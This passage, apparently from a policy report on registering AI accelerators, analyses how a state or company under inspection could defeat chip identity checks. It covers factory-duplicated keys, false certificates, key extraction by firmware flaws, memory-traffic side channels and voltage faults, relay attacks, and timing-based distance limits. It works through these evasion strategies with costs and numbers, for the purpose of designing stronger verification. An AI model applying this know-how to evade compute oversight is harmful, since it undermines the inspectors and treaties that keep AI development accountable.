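Gu and colleagues' account of the H100 is consistent with either method. Nvidia says that each attesting device holds the only copy of its identity key. Outsiders have little way to test this, because a chip behaves the same whether or not the factory has copied its key.

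Copies of secret keys kept outside a chip are attractive targets. In 2015 *The Intercept* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American spy agencies had broken into Gemalto, a SIM card maker, to steal the cards' secret keys. Gemalto said an intrusion had probably taken place but denied that it could have led to a massive theft. The spies did not need to attack finished cards because the keys also existed in files that Gemalto exchanged with phone companies.

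### How a duplicate could leave the factory

#### One key in two chips

Duplicate keys can occur without anyone planning to cheat, as happened with Estonia's national identity cards. The cards carry private keys that people use to sign contracts and vote online. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, found that the manufacturer had generated some keys outside the cards, against the security requirements. In several cases it had put the same private key into different people's cards, which meant they could impersonate each other. The Estonian newspaper Postimees reported that the contract required the cards to generate their own keys. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, a company that examined the cards, told the paper that some public keys "matched one for one".

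The CHIPS Alliance warns chipmakers about a similar risk with Caliptra. Each chip stores its seed encrypted, and all chips of the same class use the same built-in key to decrypt their seeds. Someone who copied one chip's encrypted seed into a second chip would therefore give both chips the same identity, without learning the seed itself. A corrupt employee could do this with access to only the programming equipment.

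A host that received two chips with the same secret key could register one and hide the other. If an inspector later found the hidden chip, it would give a valid answer under the registered chip's entry.

#### A certificate for something that is not a chip

The maker's signing machine receives a public key and returns a certificate, but it cannot verify what kind of device holds the private key. With Caliptra 1.0, an attacker on the factory's network could submit a key from an ordinary computer and receive a certificate for a chip. Version 2.0 adds the code in step 3 to protect certificate requests. This should stop an outsider, but not a maker that controls both the signing machine and the secret used to make the code.

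Certificate authorities have certified impostors before. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google and spy on users in Iran.

A false certificate is much more useful to a cheat before enrolment than after. Once the registry has a chip's public key, a new certificate for another key will not match the entry. But suppose a factory makes 10,000 accelerators and secretly sends 2,000 to an undeclared site. It then certifies 2,000 cheap circuits in their place, and the registry enrols them with the other 8,000 accelerators. The registry lists 10,000 chips, which matches the number expected from a count of the factory's wafers. The wafer count could have exposed extra chips, but to detect this substitution an inspector would have to notice that 2,000 of the enrolled devices could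 not do an accelerator's work.

#### A maker under orders from its government

A government could order a chipmaker to keep copies of keys or certify false devices. This risk matters less for US export controls, where the regulator and the main manufacturer are in the same country and the suspected host is abroad. But a treaty between the United States and China would cover chips from both Nvidia and Huawei, and each company is subject to the laws of a government whose compliance the inspectors would be checking.

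No government is publicly known to have made a chipmaker issue false accelerator identities. The closest American precedent is from 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would help unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order publicly, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. A chipmaker might not be able to fight a secret order this way, particularly where courts have little independence from the government.

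Compelling the company to cooperate would also defeat some of the factory's internal safeguards. A hardware security module can stop an employee from stealing the signing key, but it will still sign any request management has authorised. The CHIPS Alliance's draft *Caliptra* 2.1 specification describes secure operations during manufacture as critical but leaves them outside its scope.

### Guarding against duplicates

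#### Keys that the chip generates

On-chip generation removes the need for the factory to handle the secret at all. Flashbots suggests connecting the key's storage so that only the chip's random-number generator can write to it. The chip could also wait to generate its key until it reaches its operator, so that nobody who handled it earlier could have made a copy. (A later section discusses chips that derive keys from manufacturing variation.)

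An outsider may be unable to tell whether the maker has followed the design. Estonia's contract required keys to be generated on the card, but it still received cards with injected keys. A dishonest maker could also build a generator whose "random" output it can predict. Testing samples of the output would reveal a crude bias, but it would not expose a well-designed sequence that looks random to everyone except the maker.

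Even an honest maker can build a flawed key generator. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in software from the chipmaker Infineon that generated RSA keys for smartcards and computer security chips. Infineon had optimised the software for speed, according to Ars Technica's *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning* (2017). As a result, the keys' large numbers followed a pattern that made them much easier to factor, and an attacker could work out a private key from the public one. ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the certificates of 760,000 identity cards. These cards had generated their keys internally as intended, so this problem was separate from the duplicate keys that Parsovs found.

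The draft of Caliptra 2.1 allows a maker to combine the chip's own random number with one from the factory. If the chip mixes them properly, an attacker needs to know both. This protects against a weak generator or a leaked factory file, but not against a maker that supplied the factory number and can predict the chip's.

#### Witnesses at enrolment

An inspector at the factory could challenge every chip at the end of testing and check that no two had the same public key. If the inspector also ran a timed calculation on each chip, the 2,000 cheap circuits in the example would fail. Wafer counts would help ensure that the maker had not hidden other chips from the inspector.

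An inspector could not tell from examining a chip whether someone had copied its key, because copying leaves the chip unchanged. A second chip holding the same key might also never be brought in for testing. To find hidden circuits that leak keys or make them predictable, the inspector would need to compare the silicon with a trusted design.

Flashbots proposes assigning chips at random to independent examiners, who would publish signed results. A maker could not predict who would examine a particular chip, or easily steer it to a friendly examiner. But the proposal relies on examining chips without destroying them. Infrared imaging, which Flashbots considers promising, can show where a chip has no transistors, but it cannot show the wiring above the transistors. Small malicious changes could escape notice. Destructive examination reveals much more, but only about the chips in the sample.

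#### Public logs of certificates

A maker could publish every certificate in a log that nobody can secretly edit, using a Merkle tree like the one Cankaya proposes for TSMC's records. Inspectors would reject any certificate missing from the log. Anyone could search the log for one public key under two chip numbers, or two keys under one number. Parsovs found the Estonian duplicates by analysing certificates from a public repository.

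A careful cheat can avoid this kind of discovery. The Estonian duplicates were visible because each cardholder had a separate certificate, so the same public key appeared more than once. If a factory gave twin accelerators the same key, it could also give them the same certificate. The log would then contain one ordinary entry, no matter how many chips shared the certificate.

A log is therefore better at exposing false certificates than copied keys. With a log, a maker also could not issue one certificate to an inspector and a conflicting one to someone else without leaving evidence. Nvidia already runs a public web service that provides certificates for attestation on request, but this does not by itself prove that the company has disclosed all of them.

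#### Adding randomness after delivery

Caliptra lets an owner burn additional random values into a chip after it arrives. The chip combines these values with its original seed to compute a new key. A thief who copied only the original seed at the factory can't compute this key, so the owner can register the new key and use it for future checks.

Under a treaty, however, the owner is the host. If the host chose the values, it could combine them with a factory copy of the seed and build a second device with the same new key. The inspector would therefore have to choose the values, program them with trusted equipment and keep them secret from the host. The CHIPS Alliance also warns that someone with the stolen seed could register a forged key during this step, so the inspector should check in person that the new key comes from the chip being programmed.

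A Caliptra 2.0 chip has four slots for these values, and each can be used only once, so a second-hand buyer may find none left. This limit is manageable for a registry because a chip would need a new value at enrolment and perhaps after a suspicious sale, but not at every inspection.

### What a valid signature proves

If an inspector sends a fresh random number to the chip in entry 417 and receives a valid signature, the inspector learns that something with access to that entry's private key answered just now. The device being inspected may not hold the key itself, because it could pass the number to the real chip over a network and return that chip's signature.

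The 64 measurements in an Nvidia report are evidence about the firmware only if the chip's root of trust is sound. Someone who had copied the identity key could use an ordinary computer to certify a new attestation key and sign a report with all the expected values, and the report would look genuine.

A valid signature leaves three matters open:

- **How many devices have the key.** If a factory has made twins, each can answer correctly. A single challenge will reach only one of them.
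- **Where the chip is.** A relayed answer from a secret site is genuine, although it may arrive later than expected.
- **Whether the chip that signed is doing the work.** Signing takes very little computing power. A registered chip could answer the inspector while unregistered chips beside it trained a model. Even within one package, the circuit that signs may be on a different die from some of the processors doing the calculations.

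A missing or invalid signature is also ambiguous. The chip may have gone to a secret site, but it may also have failed, lost its connection or had its certificate revoked by mistake. The inspector would have to examine the chip by hand to find out which.

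## Copying a key out of a chip

A valid signature identifies an accelerator only while no other device has that accelerator's private key. Chipmakers try to stop anyone, including the owner, from getting the key. NVIDIA says it never exposes a Blackwell GPU's signing key to software, firmware or the server. But researchers have copied keys out of other companies' processors, in some cases with cheap equipment and without damaging the chip.

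A host with a copied key can load it into an ordinary computer, leave that computer at the declared site to answer the inspector's challenges, and run the accelerator somewhere else. This works only if the accelerator survives the extraction. For a registry, whether extraction destroys the chip therefore matters about as much as whether extraction is possible.

### Four routes to a key

| Route | Access needed | Reported cost and time | Does the chip survive? | Documented result |
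|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Control of the machine's software | Mainly expert time | Yes | Root attestation seed copied from AMD server processors |
| Leakage measured from outside | The running machine | Under $1,000, and 15 to 45 minutes | Yes | Attestation keys copied from Intel server processors |
| Induced fault | The circuit board | $8 in one headline | Usually | Protected fuses changed on an Nvidia die, with no key reported |
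| Opening the package | The bare silicon | A specialised laboratory | Usually not | Secret bits read from a microcontroller's one-time memory |

A flaw in a chip's firmware can let an attacker who controls the machine's software read a secret without touching the hardware. A host always has this control over its own servers. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's system for protecting a customer's virtual machine from the company that runs the server. Researchers chained several firmware flaws to extract the root attestation seed from the first generation of processors with this system, and could then forge reports from those processors. Finding such flaws takes skilled people, but reusing them on another chip of the same model takes little work. A firmware update can fix the flaws, but it doesn't protect a seed that someone has already copied.

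A chip in normal operation also leaks information through its power consumption, electromagnetic emissions and traffic with other parts. An attacker who can measure these may be able to work out a key. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that commercially available tools put such attacks within reach of well-funded non-state groups, at least against small cryptographic circuits. Protections exist, but they require extra chip area, power and design effort.

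Inducing a fault means disturbing the chip, for instance by briefly changing its supply voltage, so that it makes a mistake or skips a security check. *Hardware voltage glitching with success in seconds* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a September 2026 experiment by researchers at Keysight, a maker of test equipment. Their automated search took between 2.7 and 5.2 seconds to produce a fault suitable for recovering an encryption key. The target was a microcontroller on a test board, which is much simpler than an accelerator, and recovering the key from the fault is a further step. In 2021 researchers used voltage faults to extract decryption keys that protected the start-up software of an Nvidia processor found in Tesla and Mercedes-Benz cars.

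The last route is to open the package and read the secret from the silicon. IOActive, a security company, did this in 2025 to the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. The chip stores secrets in antifuses, which start as open circuits and become permanently connected when the maker programs them. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues read the stored bits with a focused ion beam. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, they concluded that antifuses are not the high-security memory manufacturers had long claimed. The work grew out of a public challenge to recover a 128-bit secret. According to IOActive (2025), the challenge mainly concerned the chip's resistance to faults.

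The type of fuse affects how hard a key is to read. Some older chips have fuses that the maker cuts with a laser, and Zonenberg and colleagues note that anyone with an optical microscope can read these. The RP2350's antifuses have 40-nanometre features. An H100's features are much smaller, so its fuses are probably harder to read, but the experiment gives little idea of how much.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

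Two results from autumn 2025 changed the estimated cost of stealing a key from a modern server. Both concern trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the server's owner. Intel has two such systems, SGX for individual programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. In both, the processor signs attestation reports much as an H100 does.

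*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the cost and duration of two attacks. WireTap, disclosed on 30 September, targeted SGX on servers with an older type of memory. It used less than $1,000 of equipment to obtain a signing key in under 45 minutes, and statements forged with that key passed Intel's own verification software. TEE.fail followed on 28 October. It cost about the same, took about 15 minutes, and worked on newer servers and on TDX as well.

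In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues took the key from a fully updated machine that Intel's verification rated at its highest level of trust, so installing every available patch did not prevent the attack. With the key, they could sign reports for programs that ran without any protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received the highest rating.

Both teams watched the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. Intel's server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer who can't read the data can still see when a value repeats. When the processor computes a signature, these repetitions reveal the key. An earlier Intel design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte. The encryption is built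 into the hardware, and Intel has indicated that it can't correct the weakness in existing processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor.

A 2020 paper had already described intercepting memory traffic, with equipment that cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The difference in cost hardly matters for a state, since $170,000 is the price of a few accelerators, but it matters more for an export rule, where the suspect may be a small reseller.

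#### Keys from CPUs, not GPUs

These keys belonged to CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run a server. Neither team extracted a key from an Nvidia GPU. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check by using a genuine report from another computer. Their attack on AMD's processors recovered keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, not the key the processor uses to sign its own reports.

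The method doesn't carry over directly to an H100. Intel's attestation key passes, encrypted, through main memory, where a probe can capture the traffic. The H100's identity key appears to stay within its security processor. The H100's memory also sits beside the die inside the package, so an attacker can't easily put a probe between them. An attacker would need a different leak, a fault or a firmware flaw.

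#### What the makers exclude

Intel and AMD both treat attacks on the memory connection as outside their threat models, the sets of attacks their products are meant to withstand. AMD plans no firmware update in response. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design protects against the cloud company's software but relies on the company not to attack the silicon. The exclusion is not absolute, since AMD's firmware now checks at start-up for a related kind of memory manipulation and includes the result in its attestation report.

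This is reasonable for a cloud customer, because a large cloud company has guards and cameras and would lose a great deal of business if it attacked its customers' machines. But a registry does face the excluded attacker, because the host owns the building, employs the guards and can take a server apart at any time. Nvidia's scheme has the same limitation.

### Attacks on Nvidia's A100 silicon

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported extracting a device identity key from an Nvidia GPU. But two attacks in the second half of 2026 defeated other protections on the GA100, the die inside the A100. Nvidia also sold this die in the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card with most of the memory and much of the computing power disabled.

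*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), presented at a conference in September, describes a software attack on the mining card. Nvidia encrypts a test version of its firmware with a debug key, which was a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant. The attackers guessed the key, read the firmware and found a flaw that unlocked the card's full computing speed and 64 gigabytes of memory. The debug key doesn't identify a particular chip, so the attack doesn't give anyone a false identity. But it shows the risk of making many chips depend on one secret, since a single guess worked for all of them.

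In November an engineer went further with a voltage fault. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, reports that the fault lets whoever has the card blow any fuse they choose, and that the cards still work afterwards. A card sold with 8 gigabytes of memory now has 80, and in one arithmetic test it ran 1.18 times as fast as a retail A100. The headline of Leong (2026), *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, puts the attack's cost at $8. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* values the mining card at $2,500 and an A100 at $20,000.

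The lock on the GA100 can therefore fail to stop a host from changing one die's fuse identifier into a neighbouring die's. The changes Kate lists concern memory, processor blocks and connections, and there is no public example of someone altering an identifier this way.

The attack also affects which chips a registry should enrol. A rule that listed the A100 but not the mining card would have missed a chip that its owner could make faster than an A100. Kate counts almost 20 products that use the GA100. A registry should therefore enrol dies according to what the silicon can do with every restriction removed, whatever name is on the package.

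The GA100 attack is evidence that a cheap physical attack can get past an accelerator's protections and leave the accelerator usable, as a cheating host needs. It doesn't prove that the H100's identity key can be extracted, because the GA100 is a generation older and changing a fuse is different from reading a secret. But a registry meant to last for decades should assume that someone will eventually copy a key from some model of accelerator without destroying the accelerator.

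### When a copied key pays

In the running example, the host has 10,000 registered accelerators and wants to run 2,000 of them at a secret site. Suppose the inspector checks the declared site remotely by asking each chip for a signature. The host then needs a stand-in for each missing chip, and a cheap computer with that chip's key is enough. The result depends on what extracting the keys does to the accelerators.

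| How extraction works | Keys copied | Accelerators destroyed | Accelerators hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always destroys the chip | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| It destroys half of the chips | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| It leaves every chip working | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| It destroys the chip, but each key serves 500 chips | 4 | 4 | 1,996 |

If extracting a key always destroys the chip, the host gains nothing. After the laboratory work, it has cheap computers to stand in for 2,000 registry entries, but none of those accelerators are left to send to the secret site.

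The host could instead give a destroyed chip's identity to an unregistered accelerator it already had. It would then have only one accelerator that could pass a signature check, whereas before it had one that could pass and a second that was hidden. This trade makes sense only in unusual cases, such as when inspectors are about to find the hidden chip or when the hidden chip is much more powerful than the destroyed one.

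#### Chips that survive

If the chips survive, the host keeps all 10,000 accelerators and hides 2,000. At TEE.fail's speed of 15 minutes per key, one set of equipment working continuously would extract 2,000 keys in about three weeks, and ten sets would take about two days. That speed is for CPUs, and a GPU may take far longer. But even at $5,000 per chip, extraction would cost much less than buying another 2,000 accelerators.

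A host can hide accelerators even if extracting their keys destroys some of the chips. If a fraction *s* of the chips survive and the host always gets the key, hiding *H* accelerators means attacking *H*/*s* of them. With 90 per cent survival, the host loses about 220 accelerators to hide 2,000. With 20 per cent survival, it would have to attack all 10,000 of its accelerators and would destroy 8,000. Below 20 per cent, it can't hide 2,000. A chip designer can therefore discourage this fraud considerably by making extraction unreliable, even if it remains possible.

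The calculation leaves out the chips that the host ruins while it develops the method. If it loses 100 in the laboratory and then copies 2,000 keys without further damage, the early losses equal only 5 per cent of the number of chips it hides. A small smuggler with 20 accelerators wouldn't have enough chips to develop the method this way.

#### Broken chips with good keys

A fault in the memory or computing circuits can disable an accelerator but leave the part that holds its key intact. The host loses almost nothing by destroying such a chip to extract its key, but the key works only for that chip's registry entry. To hide a working accelerator, the host also has to mislead the official who certifies destroyed chips.

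Suppose chip 52 has died and chip 53 still works. The host copies the key from chip 52, wrecking the chip in the process, and puts the key into a stand-in. It then reports that chip 53 has failed and hands over the remains of chip 52 under chip 53's label. The official certifies the destruction, the registry closes entry 53, and the host takes chip 53 to the secret site. The stand-in keeps answering for entry 52. If 300 of the original site's chips really died each year, the host could hide 2,000 accelerators in just under seven years.

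The inspector can make copying a key much harder by insisting that failed chips be handed over intact. If someone has already opened a chip's package, the inspector should not close its registry entry, whatever explanation the host gives. The inspector could also ask for chips soon after they fail, which would leave less time to extract their keys.

#### One secret behind many chips

Destructive attacks become useful when chips share a key. If 500 accelerators have the same key, the host can destroy one to extract the key, then use it to answer for all 500. By destroying one chip from each of four such groups, the host can hide the other 1,996.

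All the computers that validated transactions on Secret Network, a blockchain, shared one master key, which each kept in Intel's protected memory. Chuang and colleagues attacked a single machine and obtained the key for the whole network. An accelerator registry can avoid this design by requiring each chip to have its own identity key, which Nvidia says it already provides. However, a shared secret may still protect each chip's own secrets, as Caliptra's built-in decryption key does. A laboratory that extracted this key from one chip could decrypt the seed of any other chip in the same class if it also obtained that seed in encrypted form.

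#### Why one stolen key did more damage in the cloud

TEE.fail's forgeries were powerful because many verifiers would accept a report from any genuine Intel processor, so an attacker could use one stolen key to sign for any number of false machines. Because a registry lists each chip's own public key, a stolen key can be used to sign for only one entry. If the registry checked only whether the certificate led back to Nvidia, it would lose this protection, and the host could use one key to fill all 2,000 gaps.

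A cheap stand-in would also fail a timed calculation during a visit. The copied key makes the biggest difference to remote checks, which would be a registry's main checks between visits.

### Traces instead of perfect protection

No chip can withstand every attack by a state that has it in a laboratory. Ansari argues that a treaty doesn't need one that can, and that the right standard against a state is tamper evidence, meaning that an attack should leave signs an inspector can find later.

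Ansari reaches this conclusion by separating three kinds of adversary. Companies that want to avoid licence costs will mostly attack software, and existing protections can deal with much of that. Well-funded groups outside government can also measure leakage and induce faults, though probably on a limited number of chips. A state can open packages and edit circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible. Ansari would therefore make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other private groups, and make cheating by states detectable. This approach is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which doesn't expect its seals and cameras to be unbreakable.

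Shavit's case for inspecting chips in person also relies on attacks leaving visible damage. In both arguments, the host must succeed with nearly every chip because the inspector needs to find only one failure.

Suppose the host has opened 2,000 of its 10,000 chips and resealed them in working order. If a laboratory notices the damage on half of the opened chips it examines, a random sample of 30 chips has about a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If the laboratory notices only one opened chip in twenty, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for a similar chance, which is a lot of laboratory work but only 3 per cent of the site's chips.

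#### Where the argument is weaker

The four routes leave very different traces. Opening a package leaves the most, but it usually destroys the chip, so the host has the least to gain from it. A software attack may leave no physical mark at all. Someone who has measured a processor's memory traffic can remove the equipment and return the server to service with the processor unchanged. A fault that alters fuses leaves a permanent record, but the registry can recognize it only if it knows which fuses the factory had blown. A fault used only to read a key might leave no trace.

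Tamper evidence is thus strongest against the attack that is least worthwhile for an attacker. A registry can rely on it only if the chip resists the cheap attacks that leave it intact, so that the host must open the package to copy the key. Ansari's claim that a state's attacks do not scale also depends on this resistance. The claim is convincing for a focused ion beam, which works on one chip at a time, but much less so for a 15-minute measurement with $1,000 of equipment, which a state could easily repeat 2,000 times.

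Witnesses can also reveal an attack. The Ritual engineer's post calls an attack on memory traffic "loud" because, in a large cloud company's data centre, someone would have to bring in equipment, get past the guards and work on a live server. Several people would know about it, and one might talk. In a state's own facility, the guards would be part of the operation. A whistleblower could still come forward, but at much greater risk.

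The inspector also has to see the damaged chip. If the host has moved the opened accelerators to the secret site, the inspector will find only unmarked stand-ins at the declared site. Traces help when the host has to bring the genuine chips back for a visit. An inspector who examined them closely might then learn that someone had copied their keys, and that earlier remote answers under the same entries might have been false.

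#### Chips that erase their keys

A designer could also make a chip destroy its secrets when someone breaks into it. Ansari describes FlexHEG, a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to put a small supervising processor in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its keys and may blow fuses that disable it permanently. The host would then lose both the accelerator and the identity, which is worse for the host than ordinary destructive extraction.

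A faulty sensor could trigger erasure and disable an honest host's expensive accelerator, and the inspector would have to decide whether the owner had attacked it or the sensor had failed. The proposal also depends on detecting every kind of intrusion. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years to achieve.

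### Revocation and new keys

When somebody discovers that a key has leaked, the manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers will stop accepting signatures made with that key. This blocks the original chip as well as the thief's device, because both have the same key. The original then needs a new identity, or the inspector has to identify it by other means.

Revocation works best when the owner is the victim and reports the theft, but in a registry the owner may be the thief and will report nothing. The inspector might learn only that an attack works on, say, every H100. The manufacturer could revoke every H100's certificate, but that would also remove a useful check on honest hosts. It would be better to keep the entries open, give less weight to signatures from H100s, and visit more often until the chips have new keys or leave service.

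A new key helps only if the host can't steal it the same way. If the attack used a firmware flaw, the inspector can install the corrected firmware and then watch the chip receive a new secret. The new key must also depend on something the host doesn't have, such as a random value that the inspector programs into one of Caliptra's spare slots. But the weakness that WireTap and TEE.fail exploited will remain for the life of the affected Intel processors, so a host whose key was revoked could extract the replacement within an hour.

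Intel's SGX has a factory reset that gives a processor a new platform identity. Statements certifying the old identity stop being valid, so someone who copied a key before the reset can't use it to impersonate the machine afterwards. This is useful for a server that several parties handled before it reached its owner. But a reset also makes an existing processor look like a new one in a registry. The registry entry would therefore also need a permanent identifier, such as the fuse identifier, and the host would have to announce each reset.

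### Owners who vouch for their machines

The 2025 attacks require access to the machine, so several companies have tried to show that a server is somewhere attackers can't reach. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a named organisation owns a particular machine. The owner collects the machine's identifier and signs it. A verifier then checks that this identifier matches the one in Intel's certificate.

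*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) extends this idea to processors from several makers. The organisation runs its own certificate authority and issues a certificate for each CPU's unique identifier. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke the CPU's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Sakurai compares identifiers rather than attestation keys because the keys change with each security update, and reissuing every certificate each time would be a burden. The additional check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel processors.

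If a criminal extracts a key from a server in a basement and claims that the server belongs to a bank, the verifier rejects the claim because Intel's certificate ties the key to the basement server's identifier, and the bank has issued no certificate for that identifier. This check works even though the criminal can forge any attestation report, but it fails if the stolen key came from one of the bank's own machines.

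Sakurai therefore excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its own security. That exclusion removes most of the value for a treaty. If a state signs a statement that an accelerator is in its data centre and that nobody has tampered with it, the inspector must rely on the party under inspection. A dishonest state would sign the same statement for its stand-ins. If the allegations in the Supermicro-linked case are right, the buyer would presumably have signed for its servers too.

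Under export controls, an endorsement is more useful when the custodian is not the suspect. A large American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia risks its reputation and its US licences if it signs falsely, so its signature is some evidence that customers haven't had access to the hardware. A signature from a newly founded reseller is much weaker evidence.

After TEE.fail, the affected blockchain networks also relied on knowing who held the machines. According to the engineer's post, every network that published a response either already controlled who could operate a machine or added such controls, so a valid attestation alone would not be enough to join.

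A group of blockchain companies is trying a version called Proof of Cloud, in which people from other organisations, rather than the owner, witness that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control and record the match in a shared list. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, human witnessing is the only part of the scheme in operation, and it doesn't scale to checking every processor. Sakurai also considers the procedure burdensome, because adding a machine requires both physical evidence and a majority vote.

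That cost would be easier to accept under a treaty than in a commercial network, because inspectors would be visiting anyway. An inspector could watch each accelerator being enrolled and sign the entry in place of the host. But the host would regain custody as soon as the inspector left, and might need only minutes alone with a chip to copy the key. The inspector's signature would stay reliable only while seals, cameras or repeated visits showed that nobody had worked on the chip since.

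## One registered chip answering for another

A host that can't copy a chip's key may still be able to fake the chip's presence with a relay. The host leaves a shell at the declared site, which can be any cheap computer with a network connection, and runs the genuine chip elsewhere. When the inspector sends a random number, the shell forwards it to the genuine chip. The chip signs the number as designed, and the shell returns the signature to the inspector. The number is fresh, the certificate is valid, and the signature matches the public key in the registry.

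The key never leaves the chip, so making it hard to extract doesn't help against a relay. In the running example, the host can send 2,000 undamaged accelerators to the secret site, where they can answer identity checks with their own keys while doing forbidden work.

Unlike a copied key, a relay requires the host to keep the secret site connected to the declared one. If the connection fails, the shells stop answering. An inspector at the declared site can test for this by disconnecting the building from outside networks before challenging the chips. A remote inspector can't, because the challenge arrives over the network.

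### Mafia fraud and the cuckoo attack

In 1987 the cryptographer Adi Shamir was promoting a new way to prove identity with a smart card. He said a customer could use it a million times in a shop owned by the Mafia without the owners learning to impersonate the customer. Yvo Desmedt and two colleagues pointed out that the owners didn't need to learn anything. While the customer paid for a meal in a Mafia-owned restaurant, an accomplice could be buying jewellery in another shop. The restaurant's owners would pass the jeweller's questions to the customer's card and send back its answers. Cryptographers still call this mafia fraud. In 2007 Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch of Cambridge University showed that the attack worked on British bank cards.

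Bryan Parno described a version for computers in 2008. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that can sign a report about the software the computer has started. Malware on a PC could forward the owner's request to a TPM in a clean computer that the attacker controls, and show the owner the clean computer's report. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

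The attack works because the owner doesn't know which key belongs to their own TPM. Parno therefore proposed, among other remedies, that the manufacturer print a fingerprint of the key on the computer's case. A registry already does the equivalent by storing each chip's public key, so the host can't use just any genuine H100 to answer a challenge for entry 417. But the host owns chip 417 and can relay the challenge to it wherever it is, so a correct answer doesn't show the inspector that the chip is in the building.

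### Borrowed reports in TEE.fail

TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, found that Nvidia's attestation reports weren't bound to a particular machine. A report covers the GPU and its firmware but doesn't identify the server that requested it. Someone could therefore rent a GPU from a cloud company, have it sign a verifier's random number, and present the report as coming from a GPU in their own computer.

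The server's CPU should normally prevent this. A protected virtual machine on the CPU checks the GPU and exchanges keys with it to set up an encrypted channel. A customer who trusts the software in that virtual machine can also trust that it checked the right GPU. Chuang and colleagues had already extracted a CPU's signing key, so they could forge the CPU's report and skip the check. They then added a genuine GPU report from another computer, and that report passed Nvidia's verification.

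A report from a stranger's rented GPU would fail a check against the registry, because the GPU's key would not match the registered one. But any computer can still present a genuine report produced elsewhere.

### Tying the CPU's evidence to the GPU's

Chipmakers and cloud companies now offer ways to check both processors together. Intel (2026) describes a service for "composite attestation", in which software on the server collects separate evidence from the CPU and up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the CPU evidence and normally forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia. The customer receives one signed result covering all the processors.

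Putting two reports in one document doesn't prove that they came from one machine. Intel says the GPU can be in a local or a remote server. In Intel's sample result, two GPUs have signed the same random number, which shows that both reports are fresh, but a relay could deliver that number to GPUs in different cities.

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have proposed a common format for such results to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes an optional field where the verifier can record whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", as true, false or unknown. The verifier still needs a sound way to reach that conclusion. The format also depends on the hardware staying unchanged after set-up, so the operator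 has to block any attempt to plug in a new GPU. The draft dates from May 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF. It was due to expire on 22 November unless renewed.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) goes further by putting the GPU's report inside the evidence that the CPU signs, so a verifier can no longer receive the CPU's statement with a different GPU report attached. The system lets a company prove facts about how it trained or ran a model, and it slowed common operations by less than 11 per cent on an H100. But the design depends on the CPU's report being accurate, and it explicitly excludes attackers who tap the memory connection or physically swap GPUs, both of which a host under inspection could do.

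Even perfect binding would show a registry only that a certain CPU and certain GPUs belonged to one server, not where the server was. A host that moved 250 complete servers to the secret site could relay their combined reports as easily as it relays single signatures.

### How timing limits distance

A relay takes time because the challenge has to reach the genuine chip and the answer has to come back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. An inspector who times the exchange can therefore work out the greatest possible distance to the chip.

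Let *T* be the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer, and *P* the shortest time in which the chip can produce a signature, both in milliseconds. The signal spends at most *T* − *P* travelling, and half of that is the outward journey. The distance *d* in kilometres is then at most:

*d* = 200 × (*T* − *P*) / 2 = 100 × (*T* − *P*)

If an answer arrives after 25 milliseconds and signing takes at least 20, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Each millisecond that the inspector can't account for adds 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance.

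| Unexplained delay | Possible distance to the chip | What the inspector can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Another country |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Another city |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 10 km | Another site in the same city |
| 1 microsecond | 100 m | The building next door |

A quick answer shows that the key is near, but a slow one might come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested network. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A delay of 356 milliseconds would allow a distance of 35,600 kilometres, so it can't rule out any location on Earth, where no two places are much more than 20,000 kilometres apart.

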